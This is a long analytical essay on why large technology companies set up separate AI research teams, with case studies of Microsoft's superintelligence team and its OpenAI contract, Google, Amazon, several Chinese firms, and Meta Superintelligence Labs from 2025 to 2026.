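The standard argument for separate teams is much older than today's AI labs. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisation theorist James March distinguished between using a company's resources to refine what it already does well (exploitation) and using them to try things that may not work (exploration). Exploitation pays off sooner and more reliably, so a company that learns from its results tends to drift towards it. Each step looks sensible, but the company may end up very good at something its customers no longer want.

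March also showed that exploration becomes more attractive when a company has many competitors and only first place counts. Suppose each rival lab's next model is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100. A safe research plan that always scores 60 beats a single rival 60% of the time, but beats all nine of nine rivals only 1% of the time. A risky plan that scores 95 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise has a much lower average score. It beats a single rival only 39% of the time, but beats all nine 16% of the time.

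*The Ambidextrous Organization* (Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman, 2004) compared 35 attempts by established businesses to produce a breakthrough. In the most successful design, a separate unit did the new work with its own staff, processes and culture, but its head belonged to the company's senior management. More than 90% of these units reached their goals, compared with a quarter of the attempts inside existing departments. None of the cross-functional teams succeeded, and neither did any of the independent teams that lacked support from senior managers.

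The study covers only 35 cases, and companies may give separate units to the projects that already look most promising. Still, it suggests that independence alone achieves little, and that a unit also needs someone senior enough to get it money and persuade the rest of the company to use its results.

### What a separate team can offer

A separate team helps protect long-term research from product deadlines. When a model gives bad answers shortly before a launch, the people best able to fix it are often the researchers who built it, so their next project has to wait. Labs now release models so often that it may wait indefinitely. If the researchers report to a different executive, a product manager will find it harder to borrow them. A separate team can also judge its staff over several years, whereas an ordinary annual review may make someone who spends two years on a failed idea look unproductive.

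Compute for research needs similar protection. Suppose a company could earn $40 million a quarter, or $480 million over three years, by using a cluster to serve customers. It could instead use the same chips for a research project with a 10% chance of producing something worth $10 billion, an expected value of $1 billion. The research is the better investment, but its leader would have no revenue to show for almost three years, while the product team could point to $40 million every quarter. With a fixed allocation, the research team doesn't have to defend its compute each quarter. This only works if managers keep to the allocation, which OpenAI reportedly failed to do with its Superalignment team.

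Labs also argue that small teams can have greater talent density, the share of members who are exceptional. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who may need to coordinate, while a team of 100 has 4,950. If a company has 10,000 chips for experiments, each researcher gets 1,000 in the smaller team and 100 in the larger one. But a small team often depends on a large one to clean the data, maintain the cluster and deal with suppliers.

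Most big companies set pay by grade, and a nine-figure package doesn't fit any grade. A separate team can have its own pay scale, which limits how many colleagues can ask for the same pay.

Creating a new team can also change who is in charge. Dismissing the head of a research division may drive out researchers loyal to that person, possibly in the middle of a training run. A company can instead leave the old division in place and give its most important project to a newcomer, as Meta did when it put Alexandr Wang in charge of its new lab in 2025. Companies rarely admit to this motive, so outsiders have to infer it from changes in who reports to whom.

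A stated aim of building AGI or superintelligence may attract researchers who would not otherwise consider working for a company that sells office software or advertising. It also helps them judge whether their work will matter to the company. But any company can use the word "superintelligence", so a sensible candidate will also ask about the team's chips and budget.

Finally, a company may want to stop depending on a supplier. Suppose it pays $5 billion a year for another lab's models. Its own model could do the same work for $3 billion a year, but would be slightly worse, which would reduce its profit by $1 billion. The company would then have no reason to pay the supplier more than $4 billion, so it could use the in-house model to negotiate a saving of $1 billion a year, even if no customer ever used that model. This is a reason to build a model, though not necessarily to create a separate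 team, but unlike a separate team, staff who build products on the supplier's model every day have little reason to replace it.

### What separation costs

Two teams with similar aims can easily duplicate work. In spring 2022, Google's two AI labs published papers on large language models within about a week of each other. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers were making their models too large for the amount of training text, and recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. Google Research's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and had trained on 780 billion tokens, fewer than 1.5 per parameter.

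Training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Under DeepMind's rule, the same amount of computation would have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens, and that model would have been much cheaper to run. DeepMind had therefore worked out how to improve the other lab's most expensive project, but too late to help it. Duplication has some value because separate teams try different ideas, and ByteDance deliberately funds it in case people leave.

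Resentment over pay is harder to observe, but economists have measured it elsewhere. In *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card and colleagues told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those who earned more became no happier. A lab that pays a few recruits enormous sums may therefore lose goodwill among its other employees without gaining any from the recruits.

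Research may also never reach a product, and this is more likely the more a team differs from the rest of its company. Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto built a computer with a mouse and a graphical display in 1973, but other companies made most of the money from the idea. Xerox did earn a fortune from the same laboratory's laser printer, because it sold copiers and knew what to do with the invention. Google's long delay in releasing a chatbot was a failure similar to that of the Xerox computer, even though the researchers who built the chatbot wanted people to use it.

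### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft's team grew out of its contract with OpenAI. The company had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and used its models in Bing, Copilot and the Azure cloud service. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reported that Microsoft had agreed under the partnership not to pursue AGI itself. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the contract also limited how much computation Microsoft could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Goldman and Kahn that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

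A further clause made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether AGI had been achieved. The companies needed a definition of AGI that a court could apply, and the programmer Simon Willison traces how that definition changed. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as OpenAI systems that could generate enough profit to pay its earliest investors the maximum returns they were owed, about $100 billion. Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's newest technology just as it became most valuable, after promising not to build such technology itself.

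In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back less than a week later. *Microsoft's Big AI Hire Can't Match OpenAI* (Dotan and Renbarger, 2025) reports that this convinced Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its board to end their total reliance on OpenAI. By then Microsoft had spent years moving resources from its own research arm to the start-up, and it was short of people who could build large models.

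Four months later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and much of his team from Inflection to work on Copilot, its AI assistant, and other consumer products in a new organisation under him, not to build superintelligence (Microsoft, 2024). This work went badly at first. Dotan and Renbarger report that in the spring of 2025 Microsoft's finance chief showed executives a slide on which Copilot had stayed at about 20 million weekly users for a year while ChatGPT climbed towards 400 million.

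Suleyman's group was also training models within the limits of the contract. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, a text model trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that xAI had used more than 100,000 for its Grok model. Suleyman said that Microsoft needed the expertise to create the world's strongest models in-house, but that he also hoped to work with OpenAI for many years.

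The two companies signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) listed the main terms:

- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners.
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, limits on computation would still apply. They were far higher than the amounts behind the leading models of the time.
- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI.
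- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until 2030 or until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI, whichever came first.
- Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

Microsoft announced its superintelligence team nine days later. Few corporate reorganisations follow so directly from the removal of a legal barrier.

The companies amended their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still ran until 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider, including Microsoft's competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the amendment also removed the AGI clause. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models therefore no longer depended on a definition of AGI. The article cites The Information's account that the talks began because OpenAI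 wanted to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract.

### "Humanist superintelligence"

Suleyman led the new MAI Superintelligence Team, and Karén Simonyan, who had come with him from Inflection, became its chief scientist. Goldman and Kahn report that the team already included researchers from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman would not tell them how many chips the team had.

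In his founding essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) rejected the idea of a race to AGI. He described systems that would focus on particular fields, have limited autonomy and always remain subordinate to people. He argued that a medical superintelligence, for example, would be easier to control than one designed to outperform people at everything. He admitted that nobody he had met could say how to guarantee the safety of a system that keeps getting smarter.

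Suleyman's main example was MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that had solved about 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases from a medical journal. Doctors had solved about 20%, though they worked without reference books or colleagues. MAI-DxO coordinated existing models and achieved its best result with OpenAI's o3, so Microsoft's best evidence for its approach still depended partly on OpenAI, the supplier it wanted to rely on less.

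The essay's description of a narrow, limited superintelligence was difficult to reconcile with some of Suleyman's other statements. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he said that Microsoft was pursuing, and should pursue, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He also expected the team to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025), the team's recruiting page, promised a small, exceptional team, a clear mission and a growing supply of compute. It listed openings in pretraining, post-training, multimodal work and infrastructure, but also in products.

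Within five months, Suleyman was defining the goal differently. He told Field (2026), in *Microsoft's new 'superintelligence' game plan is all about business*, that superintelligence was really about whether models could deliver "product value" for millions of businesses. By that definition, a cheap and reliable transcription model counts as progress towards superintelligence. The phrase "humanist superintelligence" remained in use, but it is hard to think of a commercially useful model that it would exclude.

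Self-sufficiency has been a more consistent aim for Microsoft. Goldman and Kahn report that Suleyman had been preparing for it for about a year before the team existed. In February 2026 he spoke of "true AI self-sufficiency" in a Financial Times interview, which The News International summarises in *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*. Microsoft was also finding more suppliers while it built its own models. The same article reports that it hosted models from xAI, Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and had reportedly tested Anthropic's Claude for some office tasks.

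### The reorganisation of March 2026

In March 2026 Microsoft combined its consumer and business versions of Copilot under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had worked for Suleyman. Suleyman gave up day-to-day responsibility for Copilot but remained responsible for the models. *Announcing Copilot leadership update* contains Nadella's and Suleyman's memos about the change. Nadella wanted models that would improve products, reduce the cost of serving customers and lead to new research breakthroughs. Suleyman wrote that the change would let him put all his energy into superintelligence and deliver world-class models over the next five years.

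Suleyman told Field that he had been preparing for the change for as long as nine months. Copilot's slow growth suggests another explanation, that Nadella wanted someone else to run it. Two months later, Kahn (2026) was still asking in *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* whether Copilot could get Microsoft back on course. The two explanations could both be true, since Nadella could have given Suleyman the job he wanted while taking away the one that was going badly. Having a separate model team made this easier, because Microsoft could change who ran its main AI product without disturbing the people who trained its models.

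The new arrangement resembles the one O'Reilly and Tushman recommend. Suleyman reported to Nadella and served with Andreou and three other executives on a group that coordinated models and products. One member of that group, Ryan Roslansky, who oversaw Office and LinkedIn, announced in the autumn that he would leave (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*).

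The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* notes that Nadella once argued that AI models would become commodities, bought from whichever supplier was cheapest. It suggests that he changed his mind because the suppliers were moving into Microsoft's business. Anthropic had released Claude Cowork, an agent that works across a user's applications, and Microsoft had adapted Anthropic's technology for Copilot Cowork. If another company's model controls the work inside Office, that company could eventually take over Microsoft's relationship with the customer.

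Later that month Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, until recently the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. Hanna Hajishirzi, who led Ai2's open language model OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, a specialist in multimodal models, came with him, and all three kept their university posts. The stated mission may have attracted them. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* also gives a more practical reason for people who wanted to build frontier models to leave: Ai2's main funder had begun to favour applications over these costly models.

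Farhadi joined as a corporate vice president under Suleyman, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. By late August, *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) described him as the leader of the Superintelligence team. Suleyman still spoke to staff as chief executive of Microsoft AI in October, and he held that title in late November, when *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reported his warning that AI improving AI was a dangerous capability. Farhadi probably now runs the team day to day, while Suleyman heads the organisation it belongs to.

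### What Microsoft's team has released

Microsoft's in-house models began with speech and a modest text model, and moved towards general reasoning in 2026.

| Date | Models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, before the team existed | MAI-Voice-1, MAI-1-preview | Speech, text |
| April 2026 | MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Image-2; wider release of MAI-Voice-1 | Transcription, images, speech |
| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1, MAI-Code-1-Flash, two versions of MAI-Image-2.5, MAI-Transcribe-1.5, two versions of MAI-Voice-2 | Reasoning, programming, images, transcription, speech |
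| October 2026 | MAI-Base-2 | A pretrained base for other models |

VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models* called the April models the superintelligence team's first releases, although one of them was older than the team. Suleyman said the transcription model needed half as many chips as its best competitors. Field reports that he credited a group of ten people and said Microsoft had freed them from bureaucracy by having others manage suppliers and find data. This is the usual argument for small teams, but we don't know how a group of 30 would have done on the same task.

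The June models reached products quickly. Microsoft built MAI-Code-1-Flash into its programming tools, and said that a model it had adapted for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times as efficient. The medical work continues as a project with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, which will own the resulting model. The team has so far avoided the problem of research that never reaches a product, perhaps partly by choosing research with an obvious use. That choice leaves less time for the exploration that separate teams are supposed to protect.

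In Semafor's *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*, published around the June launch, Suleyman said Microsoft was level with the best models of a few months earlier. As part of its move toward self-sufficiency, Microsoft had already told staff in some divisions that they would lose access to Anthropic's Claude Code and should use its own GitHub Copilot instead. People familiar with the decision told Semafor that Microsoft made it partly to save money and partly to improve Copilot, and that it irritated some employees.

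The October model was a larger step. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, citing Business Insider, reports that Suleyman told staff the model was a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the compute to train. IT之家's *在 OpenAI 擅长的领域打败 OpenAI* identifies it as MAI-Base-2. The comparison measured how well the models predicted patterns in information. But pretraining is only the first stage, and OpenAI has much more experience with the later ones. By December, OpenAI had also moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

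Microsoft based the comparison on its technical information about OpenAI's models. The 2025 agreement also gave it rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Microsoft says it built every part of its training system itself and did not train on other labs' outputs, but it could still have learned from those methods. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the fourfold saving came from the new team's own ideas.

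Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a customer. According to an analyst cited by The News International, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog of future sales, and the October 2025 agreement committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A better in-house model would reduce what Microsoft pays for AI, but not its dependence on sales to OpenAI.

### Google, Amazon and OpenAI

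Google instead merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, while Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist. Sundar Pichai argued that one team with Google's full computing resources would make faster progress. The Chinchilla and PaLM papers show that the two labs had been developing large language models separately, work that a merger could combine. The combined lab announced Gemini that December, and Google is now one of the three companies with the strongest public models.

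The merger stopped two labs from building competing flagship models, but it didn't end competition for chips, as Noam Shazeer found in 2026. Google DeepMind has also taken on the Gemini app, which helps it turn research into products but makes it harder to shield researchers from product deadlines. Dean later left to found a company that could make decisions against its own financial interests, which suggests that some senior researchers wanted more independence than Google could give them.

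In 2023 Amazon created a separate AGI group, which it later joined to other parts of the company. Rohit Prasad, the head scientist of its voice assistant Alexa, led the group and reported to the chief executive, Andy Jassy. The group released the Nova models in December 2024. That month Amazon also set up a smaller AGI lab in San Francisco around David Luan and others from Adept, to work on agents, so it evidently saw some value in having a separate team within its AGI organisation.

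In December 2025 Jassy placed the AGI group, Amazon's chip designers and its quantum computing researchers under Peter DeSantis, a long-serving cloud executive with expertise in infrastructure. Prasad, who had led the AGI group, was to leave, and Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher, took over frontier model research. The group stayed together and kept "AGI" in its name. Designing models and chips together can save a lot of money, because engineers can build a chip around the calculations that the next model will need.

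All of OpenAI pursues AGI, so that goal cannot distinguish one team from the rest. The team that Lilian Weng has reportedly led since July 2026 is instead defined by its method, recursive self-improvement. Altman had already set goals for this work in October 2025, aiming for an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Product teams are unlikely to build an automated researcher as a by-product of their usual work, since customers mostly want help with their own work. A separate team can design experiments, collect examples of good research decisions and test whether a model learns from them. Its results should also be easy to put to use, because its first users are OpenAI's other researchers. But those researchers will need to share their data, code and failed experiments, so the team has to work closely with them. When Weng left Thinking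 Machines, she said she wanted a more focused job, and leading such a team would give her one.

### ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba

The Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, gives an unusually clear example of protecting researchers from deadlines. It founded its AI model division, Seed, in 2023, and in January 2025 started a programme within it called Seed Edge for long-term AGI research. ByteDance promised participants longer assessment periods and their own computing power, both of which a product schedule would otherwise threaten. Such promises are easy to make, but these are specific enough for researchers to notice if the company breaks them.

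Wu Yonghui joined from Google a few weeks later to lead Seed's basic research and now leads the division. He had spent about 17 years at Google, where he worked on machine translation and Gemini. ByteDance could put an outsider with this experience in charge of its existing researchers without building a second lab for him. Seed supplies the models for ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, so most of the division still does work closely tied to a product.

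Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI, where he had worked on agents. In September 2025 it publicly denied a rumour that his pay package was worth 100 million yuan (about $14 million). The denial suggests that Tencent worried about how the figure would look, perhaps to its existing staff as much as to investors.

In December 2025 Tencent made Yao its chief AI scientist, reporting directly to its president, Martin Lau. It also put him in charge of its language-model department and a new AI infrastructure department, which gave him control of both the models and the systems that train them. In those two roles he reported to the head of the engineering group. Yao was in his late twenties and would not normally have run two departments at a company of Tencent's size. This arrangement deals with the compute problem differently from a fixed allocation, because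 the person who wants to run the experiments also manages much of the infrastructure.

Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's compact Qwen group, resigned in March 2026. His group had handled most stages of model development itself. Chinese media reported before and after his resignation that Alibaba planned to divide the work among separate groups for pretraining, post-training and other specialities, which would have reduced his authority. Specialised groups avoid duplication and can serve several models at once, but they make it less clear who decides when the pretraining and post-training groups need different things from the same model.

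Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, accepted Lin's resignation and told staff that Zhou Jingren would continue to lead Tongyi Lab, the research division that included Qwen. Later that month, Wu put the lab and Alibaba's main AI products into one business group under his own leadership. Neither Lin nor Alibaba has confirmed that the reorganisation caused Lin's departure. Alibaba remained one of China's leading labs after he left, so the division depended less on its best-known leader than many had feared.

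### Which reasons the cases support

Of the reasons companies create these teams, the desire to stop depending on a supplier has the best evidence. Microsoft's old contract with OpenAI limited the models it could build. The new contract removed the ban on AGI work, and Microsoft announced its superintelligence team nine days later. The team has given Microsoft an alternative to OpenAI, and Microsoft has since released models that replace OpenAI's for some tasks. It still relies on other labs' models and will probably do so for years.

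There is also evidence that companies use new teams to change leaders, although none says so publicly. Microsoft, Amazon and Tencent all put new people in charge of important AI work while keeping most of the organisation beneath them. Each company had other reasons for the change, so the three cases together are stronger evidence than any one alone.

The evidence that separate teams secure compute consists mainly of promises. ByteDance promised Seed Edge its own supply, and Suleyman described Microsoft's long-term compute plan as "locked". Neither company has published how many chips its team received or whether managers later moved them. Shazeer's experience at Google shows that access to compute is a real problem, but not that a separate team solves it.

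Protection from product deadlines explains Microsoft's team even less well, since the team released commercial models within five months and judges itself partly by the savings they produce. Seed Edge fits this explanation better, at least in theory. Google and Amazon have both moved their AI researchers closer to products or hardware, which suggests their leaders now worry more about research going unused than about product teams interrupting it.

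The claim that small teams have advantages still rests on company statements. Suleyman's ten-person group built a good transcription model, but transcription is a much narrower task than training a frontier model, and the group had Microsoft's large organisation to support it. Separate pay scales are a plausible reason for creating these teams, because ordinary pay grades can't accommodate the packages that labs now offer, but none of these companies has published how its special team's pay compares with other employees' pay.

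The hardest reason to test is that a stated aim attracts researchers. Farhadi and his colleagues joined a team with "superintelligence" in its name, but they also moved from an institute whose main funder was losing interest in their work to a company that could afford to continue it. A researcher who turned down more money and chips to join a team with a better mission would be stronger evidence, but Microsoft has not named such a researcher.

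## Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025 to 2026

In the spring of 2025, Meta had plenty of money and chips, and its AI assistant had about a billion monthly users, but its models had fallen behind. Mark Zuckerberg responded by recruiting a new team at enormous cost and giving it the company's most important AI work. Reporters have covered the team closely, so it is the best-documented test of whether a large company can return to the frontier by hiring.

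### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Maverick took second place on LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released to developers later came 32nd. Meta denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

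Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, was supposed to be much stronger. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to make it much better than earlier models. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token. If Meta trained it on the 30 trillion tokens it had collected for Llama 4, training took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations by the earlier formula. DeepSeek's V3, one of the best open-weight models of the time, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifteenth as many. Meta therefore probably had enough compute for a much better model but lacked the methods to train one.

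Meta also had no reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one by then, and several of the main Llama researchers had left for competitors (Fortune, 2025). Joelle Pineau, the head of Meta's research lab FAIR, had left too. LeCun denied that FAIR was dying and called the departures a "new beginning" (Fortune, 2025).

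### The Scale AI investment

On 12 June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for 49% of the company. Scale supplies labs with training data written or labelled by people. It remained independent, but its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of his staff moved to Meta. According to The Information, Zuckerberg had been willing to invest $5 billion and Wang had asked for $20 billion.

The deal resembled a licence-and-hire deal, since Meta got the leader it wanted without buying the whole company, and the shares it bought carried no votes. Meta was then waiting for a judge to rule on a Federal Trade Commission lawsuit that could have forced it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, so it had good reason to avoid an ordinary takeover.

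The price valued Scale at about $29 billion. Investors had valued it at $13.8 billion in 2024, which would have made a 49% stake worth $6.8 billion. In early 2025 Scale was reportedly discussing a share sale at up to $25 billion, which would have made that stake worth about $12.3 billion. Meta therefore paid roughly $2 billion to $7.5 billion for Wang, his colleagues and a quick agreement, on top of what the shares alone seemed to be worth.

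The shares probably lost value soon afterwards. Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale, since few labs want a supplier that a competitor half owns. In July, Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff. TechCrunch reported in August that researchers in Meta's new lab thought Scale's data was poor and preferred to buy from Scale's competitors. Meta disputed that there was a quality problem.

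Wang was a surprising choice to lead Meta's AI work. He had never led the development of a frontier model, and *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) warned that Meta's scientists might not accept a chief who was not a computer scientist. Zuckerberg argued that Scale had been involved in almost all the leading models. A data supplier like Scale learns what its customers are trying to teach their models, but it doesn't design the models or fix failing training runs, so Wang would need other people to do that work.

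Zuckerberg had first tried to buy whole companies, approaching Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and the AI search company Perplexity. Ilya Sutskever refused to sell Safe Superintelligence, and talks with the other two failed over price and strategy. Zuckerberg then hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and Gross's investment partner Nat Friedman, a former head of the programming site GitHub. Meta also reportedly put billions of dollars into their venture capital firm. Goldman reports that Friedman was a longtime investor in Scale, so Meta's new leaders already knew each other well.

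### Eleven hires and a small team

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff on 30 June 2025, 18 days after the Scale investment. The division combined FAIR, the AI product teams and Meta's existing model developers with a new lab to build the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer, and Friedman took charge of products and applied research. The division's stated aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone".

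The memo also named eleven researchers and engineers who had just joined or were about to. *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) reports that Meta had signed four of them three days before the memo. Seven of the eleven came from OpenAI, two from Google, one from Anthropic and one from the voice start-up Sesame. Going by Zuckerberg's descriptions, eight had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI or Google. One of them, Jack Rae, had also led the work on DeepMind's Chinchilla. Zuckerberg was hiring people with experience in the areas where Llama 4 had been most obviously weak.

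He planned to continue with Llama 4.1 and 4.2 while a "small talent-dense effort" worked on a new line of models meant to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". On an earnings call a month later, Segye Ilbo reports, he said that hundreds or thousands of people can divide up improvements to Instagram or Facebook, but frontier research needs the smallest group that can keep the whole system in mind.

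This argument is reasonable because the parts of a model all affect one another. A change to the data can alter which network design works best, for example, and someone who understands both will notice sooner. But Meta kept hiring, and the Wall Street Journal reported in August that the company had brought in more than 50 people before freezing recruitment in the division. Meta described the freeze as ordinary planning. The enlarged group also relied on a division of about 3,000 people for its computers, data and products, so Meta never really tested whether a few people could do the job alone.

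### OpenAI's response

OpenAI lost eight people to Meta in about two weeks that June, according to Entrepreneur's *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’*. On 28 June, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff in a message obtained by Wired that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* reports that Chen, Sam Altman and other leaders were working "around the clock" to talk to people with offers, and that the company was "recalibrating comp", or reconsidering its pay.

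Chen promised to fight for everyone but said he would not do so if it meant being unfair to others. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei gave a similar reason for refusing to match Meta's offers. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did raise pay, and for far more people than Meta had approached, so Meta's campaign cost OpenAI money even where it failed to recruit anyone.

Apple had fewer people to lose, with only 50 to 60 on its foundation models team when the team's leader, Ruoming Pang, left for Meta in July 2025. Mark Lee, Tom Gunter and Bowen Zhang followed him, and others went to OpenAI, Cohere and xAI. Segye Ilbo reports that about a dozen leading researchers and engineers left Apple's AI organisation that year. Apple replaced Pang from within the team, then hired a new head of AI from outside in December. Meta had probably done more damage to Apple, which was already behind, than to the company it was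 trying to catch.

### Four groups and 600 job cuts

Wang reorganised the division in August 2025, less than two months after its founding. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* describes the four groups that resulted:

- TBD Lab, under Wang, builds Meta's main models. The name stands for "to be determined". It is a dedicated team in the strict sense, whereas the division as a whole also runs products.
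- FAIR does longer-term research. In his memo Wang said that TBD Lab would use FAIR's ideas in its large training runs.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, puts the models into Meta's apps.
- MSL Infra builds and runs the expensive computing systems that the other groups use.

The reorganisation dissolved AGI Foundations, the unit that had been developing Llama, and moved its staff elsewhere without laying anyone off. In October, Meta cut about 600 positions across FAIR, products and infrastructure, between a sixth and a fifth of the division. Wang told staff that with fewer people, decisions would take fewer conversations. He spared TBD Lab, which kept hiring.

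Wang was now applying Zuckerberg's reasoning about small teams to the rest of the division. But he cut the groups that TBD Lab depended on and spared TBD Lab itself, which had the most expensive recruits. Those laid off included Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR. Longtime employees could reasonably conclude that Meta valued the newcomers more than it valued them.

The new lab also had to defend its priorities within Meta. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that two senior executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth, wanted Wang's team to use Instagram and Facebook data to train a model that would improve social media feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. Separate teams are supposed to settle this conflict between exploration and exploitation. TBD Lab at least had a leader senior enough to argue with the people who ran Meta's most profitable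 products.

The basic structure was still in place in June 2026, when the founders of the security start-up Virtue AI joined. Two of them were to report to Friedman and the third to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta parted ways with the founders after about four months.

### Yann LeCun's departure

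After the August reorganisation, LeCun reported to Wang, who was more than 35 years younger and had no research career. The Information reported in October that Meta had introduced stricter checks on what FAIR could publish, and that LeCun had considered resigning over them. In November he announced that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company.

In a Financial Times interview in January 2026, LeCun called Wang young and inexperienced, and said that Wang did not understand how researchers work or what would attract or repel them. He also said that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and had sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun expected many more people to leave.

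LeCun also thought the new recruits were far too committed to large language models. He has long doubted that these models will ever reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and, in his view, don't acquire a good enough model of the physical world to plan in it. This objection would have applied just as much if Meta had hired someone with a distinguished research record to lead the recruits.

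LeCun made both criticisms after his influence had shrunk and while he was raising money for a rival approach. Wang's lack of research experience did not prevent his lab from releasing a competitive model, Muse Spark, three months after the interview. Some researchers did leave, as LeCun predicted, but none of the best-known ones has publicly blamed Wang. Muse Spark is much weaker evidence about the limits of language models, because a company can catch up with other labs that use the same method even if the method eventually fails.

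### The Muse models

Meta released Muse Spark, the lab's first model, on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after Zuckerberg's memo and almost exactly a year after Llama 4. Wang said that his team had rebuilt the infrastructure, model design and data systems from scratch. The New York Times had reported in March that Meta was postponing the model until at least May because it had trailed the leading models in internal tests, but it came out earlier.

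The testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Muse Spark among its top five models:

| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 53 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 18 |

Muse Spark was almost level with Anthropic's model on this index and five points behind the leaders. It did especially well on questions about images. Meta acknowledged that the model was weaker at programming and at long tasks done on its own, the uses businesses pay most for.

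The company also said that Muse Spark could match Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a lab that kept pace with the field would have needed about a sixth. Meta improved faster than that, as one would expect of a company that was catching up, so part of its gain was a one-time result of closing a gap that should not have existed.

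Unlike the Llama models, Muse Spark did not have open weights. Other releases followed during 2026.

| Date | Release | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Reasoning about text and images; runs the Meta AI assistant |
| By August | Muse Image, Muse Video | Generating images and video |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | A 30-billion-parameter model with open weights, small enough for a personal computer |
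| September | Muse | An agent that acts on a user's behalf |

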